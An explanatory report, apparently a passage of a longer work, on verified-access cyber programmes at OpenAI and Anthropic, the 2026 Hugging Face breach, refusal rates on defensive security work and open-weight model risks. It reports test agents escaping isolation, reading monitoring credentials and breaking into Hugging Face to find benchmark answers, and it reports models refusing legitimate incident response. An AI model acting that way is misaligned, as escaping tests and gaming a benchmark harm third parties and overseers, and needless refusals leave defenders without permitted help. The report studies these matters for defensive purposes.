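In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how the answer to one request depended on the user's access. The request was for a working demonstration of a published flaw in web software, with documentation. For an ordinary user, OpenAI's system flagged the conversation as a possible cyber risk and directed the user to the verification programme. If the request reached the model, GPT-5.5 declined to write the attack and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs an affected version. For a verified user, the same model wrote the demonstration, built a vulnerable test server to run it on,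 and documented the attack and the remedies.

The next request was to run the attack on a live website. GPT-5.5 now declined even for the verified user and offered instead to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialised work such as penetration testing, wrote a program to attack the live site and reported that it had worked on the local test server.

Nothing in that request shows that the website's owner has agreed to a test. OpenAI's vetting can establish that the user does security work, but the model has to assume that the user has permission to test this particular website.

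### OpenAI's cyber models

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who got the looser safeguards at first |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Verified users in a pilot |
| April 14 | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| May 7 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure, in a preview |
| August 10 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Customers in the new Daybreak Red tier |
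| November 5 | GPT-6 Cyber | A small group of Daybreak Red customers |

In OpenAI's February pilot, individuals who passed an automated identity check were blocked less often, and a few organisations got models with fewer restrictions. The check used a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processed (Willison, 2026).

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) came a week after Anthropic introduced Project Glasswing and took a different approach. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and thought it wrong "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised to use objective criteria and increasingly apply them automatically. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses their most sensitive abilities.

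GPT-5.4-Cyber could analyse compiled software without its source code, which helps defenders understand malware. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. In June, OpenAI released the full version and also let approved security companies build GPT-5.5's looser access into products for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

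In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red covers riskier work such as writing exploits and simulating attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed a set of advanced requests, many of them close to what an attacker would ask for:

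| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but this made almost no difference here because the model still refused. Saebo and colleagues' tests provided little evidence about trained refusal in closed models because filters did nearly all the blocking. OpenAI's result suggests that trained refusal can be a strong second barrier once the filter is gone. It provides little evidence about ordinary defensive work, where Blue is supposed to help, and the figures count answers without showing how many of them worked.

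OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only systems that a researcher has authorised. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a test in which the model is given a hard task and surrounded by services that are easy to break into but off limits. GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked one of these services in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. When OpenAI added safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked none of the services.

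This training should help an honest tester whose agent might otherwise stray onto someone else's system, as happened to most of the assisted participants in Yu and colleagues' experiment. It does little to stop a dishonest user, who can tell the model that the victim is an authorised target.

*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many servers, including 588 that were previously unknown. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the same level as GPT-6 Astra.

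Daybreak Blue has become less useful for people who want OpenAI's newest models. Under OpenAI's rules at the end of November, Blue users got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. They still faced the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra unless their organisation also had Red approval, and GPT-6.2 Astra required Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. OpenAI said in November that it was extending early access to Astra through Blue, including to individual researchers, so this restriction may ease.

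### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic began verifying security professionals in April, alongside Project Glasswing. The first version of the programme had a single level of access and covered Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos. On October 6, Anthropic introduced a version with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
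|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, simulated attacks, exploit writing | Attack tests on critical infrastructure and research on the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations whose applying team does offensive work | Organisations that test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
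| Proof required | Photo ID for individuals or business details for organisations, and a description of the work | The same, plus evidence of offensive security work | Authority to test such systems, and an account of what Red Team Access prevents |
| Approved users | No default limit, but an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None set |

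The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An established testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent client reference or redacted report. A company's own red team, the staff who imitate attackers to test its defences, must show that the company runs a serious security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

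Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. Approved users may still have permitted work blocked by mistake. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a verified penetration tester gets no extra help with biology.

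Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the public models block most cyber work, so the programme matters for many ordinary security jobs. In April, about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview. Now an independent researcher with a paid Claude account can apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work and may get an answer in two days. Anthropic has become more open to individuals than OpenAI, which mostly reserves the less restricted version of Astra for approved organisations.

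#### Records of use

Participants normally have to let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse. *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French technology publication LeMagIT, describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in exchange for models without their filters, although some filters remain. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data. Others will eventually be able to use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards instead.

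Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to several companies' models, doesn't yet support the human review of safety alerts that Anthropic's programme normally requires. For now, Anthropic therefore admits Bedrock customers only if they have a retention exemption. OpenAI treats retention separately from approval, so joining Daybreak doesn't give a customer zero retention.

#### Work for clients

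Approval initially covers only an organisation's own systems and independent research into flaws. Anthropic requires a second approval for each service or product that an organisation offers to customers, and its rules depend on how close the customer gets to the model:

- In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and the customer receives only finished work that they have reviewed.
- In a constrained product, customers can use a defensive tool but can't direct the model or see its raw output. The provider must keep data retention switched on.
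- Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts.

Penetration-testing firms mostly work for clients, so they have to pass two reviews. The Red Team Access review takes two weeks or more, and the second adds about a week. OpenAI also restricts ordinary Daybreak approval to internal work and has a separate partner programme for companies that want to serve customers.

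#### Sign-in and key rules

Defense Access currently requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and API keys that expire within seven days. From December 15, 2026, the second proof must resist phishing. A physical security key does this because it doesn't work on a fake login page, whereas users can be tricked into entering a texted code there. Anthropic will also stop allowing static or long-lived API keys. It recommends that customers' software prove its identity to get temporary credentials instead.

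The higher tiers require phishing-resistant sign-in, devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. They also require customers to switch off API keys in Anthropic's developer console. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 1.

#### The US government's role

Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application "in collaboration with the US government", but it doesn't say what officials see or whether they can reject an applicant. Some government involvement is reasonable when the work could reveal how to disable a power grid, and officials may know about threats or suspicious companies that Anthropic doesn't. But a foreign grid operator may be reluctant to tell US officials which of its systems it wants to test by attacking them, or to let those officials influence its access to a defensive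 tool.

Anthropic says most infrastructure operators should not need the top tier because Defense Access covers their usual work. Existing members of Project Glasswing are moving to Specialized Access.

### Google's programme

Google offers similar access through its Fairwind Program. Shao reports that Google used to emphasise a cheap, lightweight model for repeatedly scanning large amounts of code, but has begun giving vetted defenders its leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the cyber safeguards. Google also let vetted defenders use Argon first when it launched the model in September.

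### What verification adds to a filter

Prevention requires recognising harm, knowing who is authorised, covering every route and resisting bypasses. Verified access helps most with knowing who is authorised. Models handle claims of authorisation made in conversation badly, and a passport or business registration is much harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt. Verified access also makes bans more effective, because a banned user needs a new identity and not just a new email address.

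Even a verified security professional is authorised to attack only some systems. Anthropic asks red teams to confirm that they get permission before each test, but Claude has no way of checking this when a user names a target. A provider could ask customers to list the systems they may test, and could block attacks on any others. OpenAI mentions "approved-use scoping" as one of the improvements that would let it broaden access. Listing systems would be simple for a bank that tests only its own network, but more work for a testing firm whose clients keep changing.

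Verification lets the provider use different rules for different people, so a mistake by the public filter disrupts a verified defender less. It doesn't make a classifier better at recognising harm. The remaining prohibitions can also be hard to apply. For example, a penetration tester may copy a few customer records to prove that a break-in was serious, while an extortionist may copy the same ones to threaten the company. A ban on stated malicious intent works only against users who reveal what they are planning.

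Attackers also have other ways around these programmes. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, but Riley reports that the security company Irregular found them broadly comparable, apart from GPT-6 Cyber's advantage on long tasks with many steps. If Irregular is right, vetting adds little protection when Astra's public safeguards are weak, because an attacker who bypasses them gets much of what verified users get without proving their identity. An impostor can also apply to several companies and gain access if any one of them makes a mistake.

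### Stolen accounts and dishonest users

An attacker can avoid the vetting by taking over an account that has already passed it. The new rules on keys and sign-in reduce this risk. A seven-day limit on keys would have interrupted the attackers who used one stolen Anthropic key for about three weeks, although they might have stolen the replacement too if they still had access to the owner's network.

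OpenAI goes further with GPT-6 Cyber by accepting API requests only from approved networks by default, so a copied key doesn't work from elsewhere. An intruder can still send requests through the customer's own network, so the customer also has to protect the machines its staff use to access the model.

Some dishonest users will pass the checks under their own names. Anthropic tells applicants that bug bounty profiles, which record the flaws a person has reported for payment, are possible evidence. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have earned such payments from companies they had extorted. A state intelligence service could set up a real testing company with certified staff, then wait a year before applying. The effort would deter many criminals, but a government that wants the tool could easily manage it.

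Anthropic's user limits reduce the number of people who could misuse the access. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 organisations each filled all 75 Red Team seats and one person in 10,000 misused the model in a given year, there would be 75,000 users and seven or eight cases of misuse. A limit of 25 would cut this to two or three cases but also take the tool away from almost 50,000 honest professionals. If an organisation exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the access until it removes the extra users.

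Both companies also advise customers to give the looser access only to staff who need it. OpenAI leaves Daybreak switched off after approval, and an administrator has to enable it for particular people or projects. This limits how many accounts are worth stealing, but it leaves much of the control to the customer. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio called the two Daybreak tiers "a good first step", but argued that the controls that matter are in the customer's own network, where the customer can see what an agent is doing and limit what it can reach.

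### Who has to wait and who may not qualify

Although two days is quick for an identity check, it may be too slow for a company that applies for Defense Access only after discovering an intruder. One ShinyHunters affiliate took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so most of the damage may be done before the company is approved. Security teams have good reason to apply in advance, but a small business that hires outside experts only in an emergency may not have heard of the programme.

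Small offensive teams have more trouble getting access. Anthropic doesn't accept individuals for Red Team Access, and its route for smaller firms is closed to companies less than a year old unless they have an accreditation or a public credit for finding a flaw. These rules make it harder for criminals to get access through an invented company, but they also exclude some skilled people who work alone. Researchers in countries where OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their services, such as China, may be unable to apply, and some turn to unofficial resellers.

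A team may also qualify for a model but lack the money or staff to use it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, charities and open-source maintainers. Anthropic's Cyber Mission sends engineers to help some infrastructure operators and offers open-source projects free scans by its strongest models. Maintainers then don't have to run the models themselves, but somebody still has to check the results and install the repairs.

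Even approved users have complained about refusals. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Researchers told OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their work, and the company responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has a 95% completion rate. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, an early user, said in OpenAI's announcement that the new model took less than a day to finish some tasks that earlier models had failed to finish over weeks of occasional attempts. His praise is useful evidence that specialists can benefit, but OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

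Anthropic tells approved users to expect some mistaken blocks while it improves its filters. It says high demand is delaying Red Team reviews. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, and rejected applicants can apply again after seven days.

In April, OpenAI said it planned to expand access to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams; these figures were not a count of approvals. Anthropic gives target review times but not the number of applications or rejections. A high rejection rate could mean that the checks were catching impostors, or that honest small firms lacked the right paperwork. Outsiders could tell which only if the companies published the reasons for rejections, how many applicants succeeded on a second attempt, and how often they found misuse by people they had approved.

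## The Hugging Face breach: defenders blocked by safeguards

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to work out what the intruder had done, but the models refused much of the work because it contained real attack material. The team finished the job with an open-weight model on its own machines. The case is good evidence that safeguards hinder defenders. Critics of safeguards also cite it as proof that attackers are not hindered, but it is much weaker evidence of that because OpenAI had switched off the safeguards on the models that broke in.

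### Who noticed what, and when

Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to ExploitGym, a test OpenAI was using to measure how well they could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Neither was supposed to have direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced the models' refusals and left out the classifiers it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

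OpenAI had several earlier chances to see the problem, as its technical report of August 26 acknowledges.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an internal system as a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which staff trace to ExploitGym, but they decide that the test can continue |
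| July 5 | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken over a shared internal service, and take it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover its models' role, and it informs Hugging Face |
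| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

The monitoring tools raised alerts before the breach, but staff then erred by letting the test continue in June and restarting it in July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July how significant the agents' messages to each other were. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

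Redwood Research and METR reviewed the models' behaviour independently and took no payment from OpenAI. But they focused on July 7 to 13 and did not examine the earlier incidents or OpenAI's investigation, so the account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its detection system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, found the breach by connecting several signals. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day, which suggests its response was slower than it wanted.

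The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the breach for security chiefs, wrote on the SANS website that Hugging Face had rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. He also reported that the company said the intruder took no user data, but OpenAI's later report describes an agent downloading a private file from a Hugging Face user's account.

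### How Hugging Face investigated

The attackers left a log of more than 17,000 events, which would have taken a person over 280 hours to read at one event a minute. It was also confusing because it mixed real attack steps with the agents' monologues and test code that looked like malware.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the team used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials, and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days.

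The team first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and quotes Hugging Face as saying they "refused a large part of that work". Fable's fallback to Opus therefore did little to help the team, since Opus has its own filters.

Anthropic counts responding to a breach as benign use, so by its own standards many of these blocks were probably false positives. The timing was also unlucky, because Fable had just returned with its stricter classifier.

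The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Running it on their own machines also kept the attack data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that commercial model providers may also flag a defender's account in the middle of an incident (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

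It is hard to say how much harm the refusals did, because Hugging Face didn't estimate the time lost in its disclosure. Nor did it suggest that the delay let the intruder do more damage. But few companies could have changed models so quickly. Hosting open-weight models is part of Hugging Face's business, while a hospital or a local government might not have had the hardware or anyone who knew how to run one.

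### Why a responder's request looks like an attacker's

An incident responder might write one sentence asking what a set of commands did, then paste in thousands of log lines containing the intruder's commands, malicious code and stolen credentials. An attacker therefore wrote almost everything the classifier reads, and the one sentence that shows a defensive purpose is easy to fake.

Responders and intruders also ask some of the same questions. Both need to know which stolen passwords still work, the responder to cancel them and the intruder to use them. Both may also want to know why a piece of malware failed. If the responder uses agents to read a long log, the provider also sees a stream of automated requests full of attack material. Anthropic's cyber filters give extra weight to long agent tasks of this kind.

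Campbell and colleagues found signs of this confusion in how models responded to requests from student defenders. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They refused half of the requests that contained both such a word and a claim of authorisation.

Defenders probably could not prevent these refusals by avoiding a few suspicious words. The researchers tried to predict refusals from attack-related words and claims of authorisation alone, and did little better than guessing (0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A numerical summary of each request's overall meaning predicted refusals much better, at 0.83. The models seem to have reacted to how closely a request resembled harmful material in general, and a defender studying an attack can't avoid that resemblance.

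### How often models refuse defensive work

The studies that measure refusals of defensive work get very different results, largely because they ask the models to do different things.

In Campbell and colleagues' study, student defenders were protecting live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 43.8% of their requests about hardening systems (making their settings more secure), 34.3% about analysing malware, 18.9% about responding to incidents, and none about analysing logs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of all requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

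These models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. The automated method also overcounted refusals. In a sample of 200 answers, it flagged half as refusals, while human reviewers flagged 35%. Campbell and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper bounds.

*Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 150 real questions from an online security forum, divided equally into benign, ambiguous and high-risk. Three security experts had to agree on each question before it was included. The models fully answered nearly all the benign questions. They also fully answered 75.3% of the ambiguous ones, where the person's authorisation was unclear or the answer was dual-use. For the rest of the ambiguous questions, the model refused or left out important details, or the provider blocked the request.

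Even the experts did not always trust a defensive explanation. They classed one question as high-risk and thought a model should refuse it, although the person asking said they wanted to test whether their own website could resist password guessing from many sources.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) describes the test most relevant to Hugging Face's experience. Each model made three attempts at each of 39 hacking challenges and 31 questions from a simulated investigation, in which it had to search security logs to explain two attacks on a fictional company.

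| Model | Hacking attempts refused, out of 117 | Log investigations with a refusal, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 2 |

Fable's safeguards blocked every hacking challenge but interfered with only about 5% of the log investigations, and Fable still earned 88% of the available points. These results suggest that Hugging Face overstated the problem when it wrote that providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

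The test was probably less likely to trigger the filters than the real incident. Its logs come from a well-known public training exercise, and the agents searched them for the few events they needed. Hugging Face submitted large amounts of new attack material directly.

Even a 5% refusal rate can matter in a large investigation. If a team split 17,000 events into 170 batches and a filter blocked 5% of them, the team would lose eight or nine batches, or about 850 events. The filter would be most likely to block the batches with the most attack material, which investigators most need to understand.

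Most of the closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested blocked far more than 5% of safe requests. Their tasks all involved specific flaws in vulnerable software, where defence is harder to distinguish from attack. A refusal rate for "defensive work" therefore means little without a description of the work. None of these studies tested models on a large volume of raw evidence from a live break-in, so they can't show how often safeguards would block other responders as they did Hugging Face's.

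### The argument that safeguards favour attackers

Cisco Talos, the threat-research division of the technology company Cisco, makes the argument most fully in *The Safety Penalty*. The title refers to the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work and an analyst has to do it by hand. Attackers avoid this penalty, the paper argues, because they can choose an open-weight model that doesn't refuse, or remove the safety training from one that does. The penalty used to be worth accepting because commercial models were far better. Now that open-weight models have closed most of the gap, defenders get little in return for accepting restrictions.

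Campbell and colleagues add that the problem gets worse as defenders hand work to agents. A person can reword a refused question or try another method, but an agent may fail at that step, possibly without anyone noticing that the system is still exposed.

Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. David Sacks wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle easily. Hugging Face was more cautious, saying its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

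The argument depends on attackers having an unrestricted model about as good as the ones defenders are blocked from using, but the breach doesn't show that they do. The attack came from OpenAI's own test, which Hugging Face did not yet know when it wrote on July 16 that the attacker was "bound by no usage policy". A criminal could not have signed up for the research model that did most of the damage, or for GPT-5.6 Sol without its classifiers.

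Many real attackers also use commercial models and run into their safeguards. All the operations in Anthropic's September report used Claude, some of them through stolen keys, even though open-weight models were available. The attackers presumably thought Claude was worth the trouble and the risk of getting caught. Cisco Talos says that state-backed groups moved to their own models after providers banned them. Such a move can still slow attackers down and leave them less capable, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months.

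Defenders can download the same open-weight models as attackers, which complicates the claim that these models leave defenders at a disadvantage. But defenders often haven't prepared to use them. An attacker can spend weeks choosing a model and setting it up, while a victim may only discover the need for one during a break-in. Some organisations' own rules may also keep them from using an unfamiliar model, especially a Chinese one, and criminals have no such rules.

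Safeguards can therefore be worth having overall and still harm responders. If a refusal delays a bank's investigation by a day, the bank is worse off even if the same filter stopped a criminal elsewhere. Providers also have more reason to count the attacks they prevent than the investigations they delay, because a successful attack with their model can end up in the news.

### Ways to reduce the cost to responders

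Verified access is the most direct remedy. After the breach, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for approved defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such programmes when Diana Kelley of Noma Security argued, in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), that no leading provider offered responders a verified way around the safeguards. When both Fable and Opus block a request, Anthropic suggests that the user edit it and try again, or apply for verification if the work is defensive. Both options take time that a responder may not have during an incident.

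In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of the hacking challenges before their account passed the first level of OpenAI's verification, and 87.2% afterwards. They don't attribute the whole difference to verification, because the model or OpenAI's systems may also have changed in between. The model's score on the log investigations fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. It had not refused any of those tasks before verification, so verification was unlikely to help much.

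Narrower filters would help people who haven't applied for anything. A provider could let a model explain attack material but block requests to improve or use it. GPT-6 Astra, released after the breach, already behaved much like this in Saebo and colleagues' tests. Linder and colleagues' approach would probably also favour much of Hugging Face's work, because summarising an attack that has already happened usually contributes little to it.

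An attacker could exploit such a rule by pretending to be a victim. For example, a criminal whose malware keeps failing could paste in the log and ask for an explanation. The explanation would be useful even if the model refused to write the fix. The rule would still block the most valuable help, and the provider could look for accounts that claim to be investigating a suspicious number of break-ins.

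Defenders can also prepare a model of their own. Hugging Face recommends testing one before an incident, and Lee writes that "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Cisco Talos describes four ways to do it, each with drawbacks:

- An organisation can run a model on its own hardware, which gives it full control but is expensive and requires specialist staff.
- It can rent machines from a company that adds no filters of its own, though dedicated capacity is often scarce.
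- It can use commercial models for most work and automatically send refused requests to its own model, but then it has to make sure that both models interpret requests in the same way.
- Organisations in one industry can share a model, if they can agree on the rules and it can cope when a major attack affects them all at once.

The third option is probably the most practical for many companies, because they keep the better commercial model for most tasks and need their own only when it refuses. It works like Anthropic's fallback, except that the customer chooses the second model. In *Sorry, I can't help with that*, Cisco Talos makes clear that it isn't opposed to safeguards, but wants the security team to set them and be able to lift one temporarily. This makes sense for an organisation defending itself, but a provider can't give every customer the same freedom, because some are attackers.

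### Why controls on customers could not have prevented the breach

OpenAI ran the models itself in this case, so there was no customer misusing a product whom identity checks, account bans or verified access could have stopped. The safeguards in OpenAI's products were not in use, so the breach is not evidence that they failed.

OpenAI's later tests suggest that safeguards might have helped. The company found that its product classifiers would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products made the models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. A separate reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for.

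If OpenAI had left the blocking classifiers on, the test would have measured the safeguards instead of the models' abilities. OpenAI could have set the classifiers to flag activity without blocking it, but the agents were supposed to write exploits, so a classifier for exploit writing would have flagged the permitted work along with the break-in. A useful monitor would have had to detect attacks on anything outside the test, and someone would have had to stop the test when it detected one.

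Such a monitor also needs protection from the models it watches. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's internal systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. OpenAI has since begun isolating its tests more strictly and plans to monitor the models' written reasoning as well as their actions. Other companies have reason to do the same because Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also broken into real systems during tests.

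## Open-weight models: release without provider controls

Attackers can get GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face's investigators used when commercial models refused, as easily as defenders can. The Chinese company Z.ai published the model's parameters, also called weights, in June 2026. Once people download a model like this, its developer can't filter their requests, check who they are or cut them off. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Anthropic had given vetted organisations access to Mythos 5 roughly five months earlier.

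### GLM-5.2

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 under the name Zhipu AI. Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that the company gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers on June 13 and published the weights three days later. Z.ai chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model if they keep a short copyright notice. The model has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes, so an ordinary office computer can't run it, but people can rent machines that can.

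CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. Newer closed models scored higher on CAISI's two main cyber tests, which were ExploitBench (41 Chrome flaws) and a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

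| Model | ExploitBench score | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI ran the closed models without their providers' filters, so the scores reflect the models' capabilities rather than the help a customer could get from them. An attacker may get more help from GLM-5.2 than from a stronger model that blocks the request.

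### Which controls disappear

A request to Claude or ChatGPT passes through the provider's computers, where classifiers can check it, but a request to a downloaded model never leaves the user's machine. The developer can publish a classifier along with the weights, but the user can leave it off. Users don't need an account, so the developer has no identity to check and no account to ban. It also has no record of prompts and answers to search for misuse.

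AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the loss of provider controls is permanent. When Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could withdraw the model and add a classifier. Z.ai could publish a safer version of GLM-5.2, but it couldn't recall the copies people already had.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can restore some controls by keeping records and closing accounts. These controls may stop a careless attacker, but a determined one can switch hosts or run the model privately.

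### Safeguards that can survive a download

Refusal training is stored in a model's weights, so people who download the model get it too. In one of CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved writing exploits with no stated malicious purpose. These results show how the model behaves with its original training intact. AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

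Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. In August, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that the company also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Z.ai can enforce that restriction only on its own service, because it can't control what people do with the published weights.

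The extra work on safeguards seems to have achieved little. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI and AISI also met little resistance when they tested other open-weight models.

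A developer can instead try to keep a model from learning a dangerous ability by removing relevant material from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this for biological weapons. The filtered models resisted misuse even after further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been removed, far more than models with other safeguards could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt.

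This is probably harder to do for cyberattacks, because finding and exploiting flaws draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot tried it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
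|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Removing the material lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The figures don't show whether someone could restore the lost ability with further training. An attacker might instead use DeepSeek's model, which already scored higher. Removing such material from one company's models does little unless its competitors do the same.

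The decision whether to release a model is the only one of these controls that users can't undo, but it works only until the developer publishes the weights. A company can test a model first and keep it closed if the results are too worrying. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which gave vetted security partners time to evaluate it, and then released it under the same permissive licence as GLM-5.2.

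### How far open-weight models trail

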